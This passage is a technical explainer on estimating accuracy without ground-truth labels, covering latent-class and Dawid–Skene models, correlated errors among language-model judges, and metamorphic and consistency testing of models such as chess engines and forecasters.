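Suppose A and B agree on 74 percent of the scans, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of A's d, so d is 0.8 and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A right only 10 percent of the time. Reversing all three judges' answers would not change how often they agree, so the evaluator has to rule out the negative root with outside knowledge, usually by assuming that the judges do better than guessing.

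### Three judges and seven unknowns

Many judges are better at recognising one kind of item than the other. A latent-class model allows for this by giving each judge a sensitivity, s, and a specificity, c, and treating the true label as a hidden, or latent, variable. If a share p of the items is positive, the probability that the first two judges say yes and the third says no is

p × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − p) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × c₃

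The model has seven unknowns: p, three sensitivities and three specificities. Three judges can answer in eight patterns, but only seven of the frequencies can vary independently because they add up to 1. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, use this count to explain why three imperfect tests can be enough to estimate how common a disease is. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, proved that the equations have exactly two solutions if the errors are independent and every pattern occurs at least once. The solutions are mirror images, and *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* notes that choosing between them is usually easy, since a sensitivity of 90 percent is far more plausible than a false-positive rate of 90 percent.

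Having as many equations as unknowns is not always enough to determine the judges' accuracies. If one of the three judges guesses at random, its answers carry no information about the others, and the evaluator effectively has two judges.

Two judges on one population leave five unknowns and only three free frequencies. Consider 100 scans, half of them positive:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
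| A says yes | 34 | 16 |
| A says no | 16 | 34 |

These counts fit two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently. They equally fit a perfect judge A and a judge B who is right 68 percent of the time. More scans from the same population would not help the evaluator decide between the two explanations.

### Two judges in two populations

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second population can supply the missing information. Suppose the same two judges also label scans from a clinic where the disease is rarer. There are now six unknowns: the prevalence at each clinic and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Each clinic supplies three free frequencies, so there are also six of those in total.

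In the example, each judge says yes to 50 percent of the scans at the first clinic. Suppose each says yes to 26 percent at the second. When prevalence changes, a judge's share of yes answers changes in proportion to s + c − 1, which is called Youden's J. Both shares are 24 points lower at the second clinic, so both judges have the same J. This rules out the case in which A is perfect, with a J of 1, and B is right 68 percent of the time, with a J of 0.36.

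*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions. Prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must perform equally well in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true disease status. The second assumption fails if, for example, one clinic sees milder cases that are harder to recognise. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two prevalences are similar.

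Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, apply the idea to a single dataset. They split it into items that a model scores high and items that it scores low, and treat these as the two populations. The model need not be accurate, but the groups must contain different shares of positives. Each rater must also be equally accurate in both groups, which is doubtful if one group contains more of the hard items.

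### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With three or more judges, evaluators commonly estimate error rates by a method that Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed for patient records. It also works for labels with more than two categories. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the judges' error rates:

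1. Give every item a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each judge's error rates.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible label for every item, given all the judges' answers.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting each item in proportion to those probabilities, and return to step 3 until the figures stop changing.

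Suppose three judges label 200 scans with these results:

| Answers | Scans |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 94 |
| A and B agree, C differs | 42 |
| A and C agree, B differs | 42 |
| B and C agree, A differs | 22 |

In each row, the majority vote is yes on half of the scans. The estimated prevalence is therefore 50 percent, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal. A matches the majority on 178 scans (89 percent), and B and C each match it on 158 (79 percent).

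Now take a scan on which A says yes and the others say no. If the scan is positive, the probability of these answers is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. If it is negative, the probability is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. The probability that the scan is positive is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36 percent. The algorithm does this for all 200 scans and then recalculates the judges' accuracy:

| Round | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Probability that A is right when B and C disagree with A |
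|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The counts are exactly what independent judges with the final accuracies would produce on average. On the 22 scans where A disagrees with all the other judges, the algorithm's final answer goes against the majority. The algorithm takes many rounds to reach that answer, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Hanada and Futami caution that it may not reach the best solution in a limited number of rounds.

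### What happens when judges share mistakes

Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time, B is right 70 percent of the time, and C is a copy of B. A agrees with each of the others on 66 percent of the scans, and B and C always agree. The formula for three judges then estimates that B and C are always right and that A is right only 66 percent of the time. A, the best judge, gets the lowest estimate because the formula counts the agreement between B and C as evidence of their accuracy.

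Partial dependence can also change the results a great deal. In Lewis and Torgerson's example with 200 subjects and three tests, the estimated prevalence was 36.2 percent when the model allowed two of the tests to make related errors on diseased subjects, but 18.3 percent when it assumed independence. They also cite one of the few comparisons with a definitive test, in which a latent-class model estimated a prevalence of 42 percent when the true prevalence was 54 percent. The model also overestimated the tests' accuracy.

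An evaluator can add a term to the model for each pair of judges that might share errors, but each term adds an unknown. With three judges and one population, the model already has seven unknowns before any such term is added, and the data supply only seven free frequencies, so they cannot show whether the extra term is needed. Lewis and Torgerson consider independence plausible only for tests that rely on different biology, such as a tissue examination and a genetic test. Language models rarely differ this clearly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes their shared failures to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts, and proposes modelling the dependence directly.

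### Shared mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used existing results for 71 models on 14,042 MMLU questions and for 349 models on 12,032 mostly ten-option questions from another leaderboard.

| Dataset | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
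|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| Second leaderboard, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

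Some of this overlap has other causes. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would match more often than the random baseline. Kim and colleagues counted errors against the official answer keys, so faulty keys probably add to the overlap, especially between strong models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows a law question that none of the 71 models answered correctly. The key is D, but five of the six models whose answers appear on the page chose B, which could reflect a shared mistake or a faulty key.

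Shared errors make a panel of judges much less informative than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel, using the formula

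k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0 percent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene algorithm and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall from the accuracy expected of independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Even so, a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it appeared, since 9.1 percent of unanimous votes were wrong.

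### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Developers also use agreement to decide which answers to trust, often by asking one model the same question many times. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement predicts correctness, using 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA and AIME. Fifty-three people on a graduate course put each question to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

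GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers of any model tested, but its consistency was one of the least reliable signs that an answer was correct. On 77 percent of the GPQA results, at least 80 percent of its answers to the question were the same, but 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62 percent of the results, and 36 percent of those majority answers were wrong. These are older models, and Ding did not test OpenAI's models trained for reasoning.

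A smaller test compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About 31 percent would have matched by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The overlap was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (10 of 14) and lower with Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12), where it could have been due to chance.

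A preference for certain answer letters can cause some of this dependence. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time, and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81 percent of its replies when the options were in their original order.

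Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions. The remaining pattern was barely stronger than chance and depended on a few models, including pairs of near-duplicates. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option a model chose. Ali also found that a single model's errors on different questions were linked when all the questions in a run shared the same random seed or worked examples. Evaluators can remove these artificial sources of agreement by rotating the options and using a separate seed for each answer.

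### Looking for dependence without labels

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried to detect shared errors from the answers alone. Their first test solves the equations for three independent judges, which gives a formula for prevalence that contains a square root. In a finite sample, the true prevalence must be a ratio of two whole numbers, such as 83/200. If the square root makes the solution irrational, the judges' errors in that sample cannot be exactly independent.

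This test has limited practical use, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Real judges nearly always have slightly correlated errors, and an irrational solution does not show whether the correlation is large enough to matter.

Their second test uses four judges, who form four trios. Each trio gives an estimate of the prevalence and of its members' accuracy. If the estimates conflict, the judges' errors cannot all be independent. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjectured that the reverse also holds, so that if all four trios are consistent, the errors of any two or three judges are uncorrelated. They explored this in experiments on three public datasets but did not prove it.

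A simple case appears to contradict the conjecture. Suppose four judges look for lesions in images, and dust on the lens looks exactly like a lesion. Each judge decides whether a lesion seems to be present, and their errors in judging this are independent. All four trios will then give consistent estimates of how well the judges detect the appearance of a lesion, rather than lesions themselves. The judges will usually be wrong together on the dusty images, and no analysis of their answers can reveal this, because the answers would be the same if the dust were real disease.

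### Certifying a model that may be better than its raters

A model can be more accurate than the people whose labels serve as its reference. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proposed a way to show this without knowing the correct answers. They calculate an upper limit on the average rater's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the rater's upper limit, they conclude that the model is more accurate than the average rater.

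The upper limit comes from how often raters agree. Two raters agree whenever both give the correct answer, and they may also agree on a wrong one. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and one rater is at least as likely to be right when the other is, then

share of items on which they agree ≥ probability that both are right ≥ a₁ × a₂

Xu and colleagues average this over all pairs of raters, including each rater paired with themselves. The average of the products is the square of the raters' average accuracy, so

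average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

If many raters agree with one another on 81 percent of items, the average rater can be right on at most 90 percent. This limit rises to 91.0 percent for ten raters and 93.5 percent for three, because the calculation includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves, which counts for more when there are fewer raters.

Shared mistakes raise agreement, which makes this limit less strict but still valid. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter version that leaves out the self-pairs and depends more on the assumption about correlation. If two raters are each right on 80 percent of scans but never err on the same scan, they agree on 60 percent. The tighter version would then limit their average accuracy to at most 77.5 percent, below the true 80 percent.

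The lower limit is the model's score against the raters' combined label, usually a majority vote. This limit is valid only if, on items where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. With two options, this means the model repeats fewer than half of the wrong combined labels.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and SST, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews:

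| Task | Tighter limit for the average rater | Strict limit | Model and its score | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | SemBERT, 91.9% | 99.99% |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | An early pretrained transformer, 89.9% | 92.7% |
| SST, two classes | 93.9% | 96.0% | StructBERT, 97.1% | 62.1% |
| SST, five classes | 66.0% | 79.0% | RoBERTa with Self-Explaining, 59.1% | Not certified |

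The confidence figures use the tighter limit and account only for the finite number of test items, not for the possibility that an assumption is false. The assumption about the model is more doubtful, because models trained on similar crowd labels can learn the crowd's mistakes, as the ImageNet audit suggested. Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues checked them on two tasks, identifying the most common colour and the most common shape, with 100 computer-generated images for each. But the models in that check had not learned from the crowd workers' labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct labels to test the assumptions where possible. A certificate also does not show how the model compares with the best rater or with several raters working together.

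### Calibration with unreliable labels

Some uses of a model depend on its probabilities as well as its yes-or-no answers. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the scans to which it gives an 80 percent chance of disease show disease. Hanada and Futami showed in October 2026 that rater errors can bias a check of calibration. They also showed that labelling more items, averaging the raters' labels or taking a majority vote is not guaranteed to remove the bias.

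Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives many scans an 80 percent chance of disease, and each rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Each rater will call 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66 percent of these scans positive, so the model will look overconfident by 14 points. Averaging the labels of any number of such raters still gives 66 percent. If the raters err independently, a majority vote of three gives 72 percent and a vote of five gives 76. Larger panels would come closer to 80, but errors that all the raters share would remain.

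If the evaluator knows the raters' error rates, the Rogan–Gladen calculation recovers the true share: (0.66 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80. Hanada and Futami estimate the error rates with Hui and Walter's two-population method or the Dawid–Skene model. They assume that raters err independently and at rates that do not vary with the model's score.

Hanada and Futami also adjusted models' probabilities to fit the labels. On a set of US census records with simulated rater errors, fitting to the raters' uncorrected labels raised the average calibration error from 6.6 points to 9.2, while fitting to corrected labels lowered it from 6.6 to 0.8.

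They then used real human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles, where the assumptions may not hold. Fitting the probabilities to the raters' average reduced the calibration error measured against that average from 2.8 to 0.5 points, but increased the error against the dataset's original labels. Fitting them to the corrected labels increased the error against the raters' average and reduced the error against the original labels.

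## Metamorphic testing: checking relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing needs only the system under test, whereas estimating accuracy from agreement takes several judges who answer the same question. The tester runs the system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as correct outputs must be. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 0.5 radians, but the sine of any angle x must equal the sine of π − x. If a program returns 0.479 for 0.5 and 0.491 for π − 0.5, at least one result is wrong, although the test does not show which.

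Tsong Yueh Chen, Shing Chi Cheung and Shiu Ming Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They wanted to learn more from tests that a program had apparently passed, since these can miss errors. Their method used the input and output of each such test to build more tests. It did not assume a test oracle, and it later became a common response to the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it.

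### How a metamorphic test works

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs must relate when inputs are related in a specified way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test, x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation between the outputs. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁), apart from rounding error.

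Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative:

1. Choose a source input, such as "The movie is good."
2. Transform it into a follow-up input. Replacing "good" with "excellent" gives "The movie is excellent."
3. Run the model on both sentences.
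4. Check the relation, which here requires the two labels to be the same.

If the model labels the first sentence positive and the second neutral, it has mislabeled at least one of them. The tester does not have to record the right label for either. A script can apply the same replacement to thousands of reviews, so most of the human work goes into writing the relation.

The relation has to suit the type of output. If the model gave a score from 0 to 10 instead of a label, replacing "good" with "excellent" could rightly raise the score, so the tester should require only that the score does not fall. Other relations require a particular change in the output. If a model has to say how two people are related and the tester swaps them, the answer should change from "parent" to "child".

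Some relations follow from the problem itself. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* describes an early example, a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A large network has too many paths to check by hand. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x.

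### Bugs in code and unsuitable models

In 2011, Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues set out relations for classifiers in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*. Most of these relations change the training data. The tester trains the classifier once on the original data and once on the changed data, and compares its predictions for the same case. Examples include:

| Change | Expected effect on the prediction |
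|---|---|
| Put the attributes in a different order in every record | None |
| Swap the names of the classes | The same class under its new name |
| Add an attribute that has the same value in every record | None |
| Add the test case to the training data with its predicted label | None |
| Multiply the values of an attribute by a constant | None |

Whether a violation shows a bug depends on the algorithm. The nearest-neighbour algorithm, for example, gives a new patient the label of the most similar patient in the training data. It measures similarity by adding up the squared differences in age, height and other attributes, so the order of the attributes does not affect the result. If reordering them changes a prediction and rounding cannot explain the change, the code does not implement the algorithm correctly. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle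 Enhancement via Large Language Models*, call such a relation a necessary property of the algorithm, and therefore of any program that implements it.

The last relation in the table, unlike the others, can fail even when the code is correct. Suppose a new patient is 50 years old and 1.80 metres tall. Patient A is 51 and 1.80 metres, and Patient B is 50 and 1.60 metres. With heights in metres, A is at a distance of 1 and B at 0.2, so B is nearest. With heights in centimetres, A is still at 1 but B is at 20, so A is nearest. If A and B have different labels, changing the units changes the prediction. A doctor would reasonably expect the units not to matter, so the violation shows that this form of the algorithm is unsuitable unless someone first puts the attributes on a common scale.

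Xie and colleagues called the first kind of check verification and the second validation. They used their relations to find real faults in a popular open-source classification program. They also found that code could have faults even when its accuracy looked normal in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing.

A tester can also be wrong at first about which properties an algorithm must have. For example, reordering the attributes can change the predictions of a correctly programmed neural network, because training starts from random weights and reordering gives each attribute different starting weights.

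For large trained models, nearly all useful relations are expectations of the second kind. A neural network's mathematics does not guarantee that two paraphrases will get the same answer. *From Principles to Practice* tested a satellite-image model against four relations, including that its output should change in a consistent direction as a standard measure of green vegetation rises. The model had strong overall accuracy but violated this relation in 47.2 percent of cases. The researchers then added training examples aimed at two of the other relations and constrained the output to follow the vegetation relation. Violations across all four relations fell from 24.1 to 3.8 percent. Part of that drop was guaranteed, because the constraint made violations of the vegetation relation impossible, whether or not the model's answers were right.

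### A large study of language models

Cho and colleagues published the broadest study of metamorphic testing for language models in November 2025. They searched 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, none published before 2018. From these they catalogued 191 relations for 24 tasks. Most of the relations required the output to stay the same when the input changed.

They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2. The models performed four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. For each task, the source inputs came from 1,000 random items in a labelled dataset. They tested 561,267 groups in total, each made up of a source input and its follow-up inputs.

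On average, the models violated a relation in 18 percent of groups. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14 percent) and Hermes 2 the highest (21 percent). Rates for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 percent. The 80 percent rate was for a relation that swaps two things in a directional relationship and requires the answer to reverse.

Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check whether each source answer was correct:

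| | Source answer matches the label | Source answer differs from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

These are rounded averages, so they add up to slightly more than 100. By these figures, the relations failed in only about 27 percent of the groups with a wrong source answer (10 of 37) and about 17 percent of the groups with a right one (11 of 64). A violation was therefore only weak evidence that the source answer was wrong.

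This is partly because the two oracles check different things. The label applies only to the source answer, while the relation compares the source answer with a follow-up answer that has no label. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that a text neither supported nor contradicted a claim about a man performing. After a paraphrase, it answered that the text supported the claim. An ordinary test, which uses only the first version, would have recorded a pass. The 11 percent includes such cases and false alarms. The 27 percent consists mostly of groups in which the source and follow-up answers were wrong in the same way, which a relation that requires equal answers cannot detect.

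The labels were also imperfect. In the task of naming relations, a text could support several correct answers, and the researchers picked one at random as the reference. The metamorphic relation held but the source answer differed from the label in 57 percent of the groups for that task, compared with between 13 and 23 percent on the other three tasks. Some of the answers counted as errors that metamorphic testing missed were therefore probably correct.

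### False alarms

A metamorphic test raises a false alarm if the transformation changes the correct answer without the tester realising it. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, a program that introduced spelling mistakes changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The relation required the same answer to both questions, but someone who read only the second might not understand it.

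The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real mistakes by the model. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of the other 38 percent. Some came from the small language model that the researchers used to check whether two free-text answers had the same meaning, which did not always match "unknown" with a longer reply that the passage gave no answer. In other cases the answers differed but were both correct, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I.

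Earlier studies of language systems found false-alarm rates between 0 and 57 percent, with the highest in translation. In the new study, the researchers sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations that rarely failed counted as much as those that failed often. The 38 percent is therefore not an estimate for all the violations in the study.

Repeating a test does not reliably remove false alarms, because some come from faulty transformations that produce invalid pairs of inputs, which stay invalid when the test is rerun. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failing groups nine more times, and 28 percent failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21 percent of the real mistakes recurred in every run, compared with 46 percent of the false alarms from faulty transformations.

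Terragni suggests running a fixed set of tests whenever developers change a model or its instructions, and checking whether the failure rate rises. Persistent false alarms do less harm in this comparison, because the same invalid pairs appear before and after the change.

False alarms are rarer when a transformation has an exact definition. Squaring x and −x must give the same result, and checking this requires no judgement about meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that transform program code, in which testers might replace one kind of loop with an equivalent one and check whether a model's prediction changes. Such transformations seem similarly precise, but Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which many publicly shared code transformations changed what the program did.

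### Passing without being right

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy the sine relation, and so would one that returned twice the sine. Similarly, a sentiment model that labels every input "neutral" passes every test that requires two labels to be the same.

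Testers can catch a model that always gives the same answer by adding relations that require the answer to change. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* uses both kinds of relation on word problems. One edit adds a redundant clause stating that all quantities are exactly as given, so the answer must stay the same. The other changes a condition that affects the answer, for example by reversing a comparison or scaling a quantity. A model that has memorised the answer to the original problem can pass the first test and fail the second.

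These relations can also fail for some inputs. Changing "the larger number" to "the smaller number" does not change the answer if the two numbers are equal. A model can also pass both kinds of test and still always be wrong. For example, a classifier that labeled every positive review negative and every negative review positive would keep its label after a harmless edit and change it when the meaning reversed.

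Zheng and colleagues warn that rephrasing a question to look for contradictions also misses false claims that the model repeats in every version. Relations that link an answer to something the tester already knows are stronger. One system in their survey takes facts from a source such as Wikipedia, derives further facts by logical rules, and checks the model's answers against them.

### Relations that language models propose

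Finding suitable relations for each new task often takes expert knowledge. Of the 93 studies in Zheng and colleagues' survey, 34 used language models to help with metamorphic testing, and some of those used the models to propose relations. An early study of nine systems found that ChatGPT could suggest correct relations, but many of its suggestions were vague, unjustified or wrong. A later study of 37 systems found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed some valid relations that human testers had overlooked, along with plausible but incorrect ones.

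Results were better in a study of a program for heat and fluid calculations like those used in nuclear engineering, where the model's instructions included specialist knowledge and experts reviewed its suggestions. The model found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a "validity bottleneck" may partly replace the shortage of relations, because people still have to decide which suggestions are true.

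Qian and colleagues had three language models propose relations for ten test programs that exercise software libraries. Manual checks found 77.3 percent of the 3,475 proposed relations applicable. An invalid relation can do more damage than a wrong label, because a wrong label affects one test item, while a tester may apply the relation to thousands of inputs and get false alarms on many of them.

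### Consistency checks when people cannot grade the answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied metamorphic testing to decisions that people cannot reliably grade. A chess engine may evaluate a position better than any human player, nobody can yet score a forecast for 2035, and lawyers may disagree about a judgment. In each case, people can still recognise when two decisions are incompatible.

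Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays chess far better than any human, gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues tested it using four relations. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game if there are no pawns and castling is not possible. Exchanging White's and Black's positions should give the player to move the same chances. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the expected result. Making the engine's recommended move should not change the expected result either, apart from a small change as the end of the game comes closer.

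| Relation | Positions tested | Values differ by more than 0.1 | Values differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but could matter. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0 percent, because the move let White force checkmate. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did.

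For forecasting, the researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on questions that had not been resolved. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and a paraphrase should not change a forecast. Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower. Forecasts for two events, A and B, must also satisfy Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

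Each check gave a violation score from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of tests with a score above 0.2:

| Model | Opposites | Paraphrases | One-way quantities | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the score for opposites is the size of the gap, while the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap. A gap of 0.04 is therefore enough to score 0.2 on Bayes' rule. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, accounting for less than 20 percent of the strong violations on paraphrases when the researchers asked the same question four times.

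In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their real criminal records. Fluri and colleagues then made versions of each record that were clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5 percent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

A second model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its prediction. But when the researchers paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation". Only 7 percent changed in the other direction.

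### Consistency and accuracy in later work

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced the separate violation scores with a common unit. They calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against inconsistent forecasts in a simulated market. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

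−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 for an event and its opposite score 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because an error matters more when a forecast is close to certain. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded the threshold on 58 percent of the pairs drawn from forecasting websites.

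Paleka and colleagues used ten checks. A forecaster that always gave a probability of 0.5 would pass seven of them, including those for opposites and paraphrases. It would fail the check that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both P and Q, because it would answer 0.5 for all three, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

That check was also one of the best predictors of accuracy. Across the forecasters in the study, its violations correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the relationship arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The study also covered few models.

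Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove opportunities for guaranteed profit. This reduced violations of the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts made it more consistent, although the training did not target consistency.

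The result depends on how the evaluator obtains the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's violation score for opposites was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated it in words. It also matters whether the evaluator asks the questions in the same chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within a single chat as a weaker requirement than consistency across separate chats.

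Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that GPT-5.1 still gave inconsistent forecasts when it could search the web. They trained a smaller model to read a group of related forecasts, together with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. The table compares it with three other methods on 1,587 questions. Negative figures are improvements:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities must add up to 1 | Change in violations where one event implies another |
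|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Mathematical adjustment to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent.

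## Comparison with a second system, within a tolerance

Metamorphic testing compares a system's outputs with one another, but a tester can also compare them with those of a second system built for the same task. Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed this in 1981 for programs whose correct output nobody knows, and called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Another programmer writes the pseudo-oracle from the same requirements, the tester runs both programs on the same inputs, and someone investigates every difference.

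If the requirements allow only one right answer, a difference between the outputs proves that at least one program is wrong. Someone still has to work out which, but checking a few disputed cases by hand takes far less time than checking every output. Agreement proves much less, because both programs may contain the same error. For example, if two programs that count the days between dates both treat 1900 as a leap year, which it was not, they will agree on a wrong answer whenever the period includes the end of February 1900.

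### Programs that fail together

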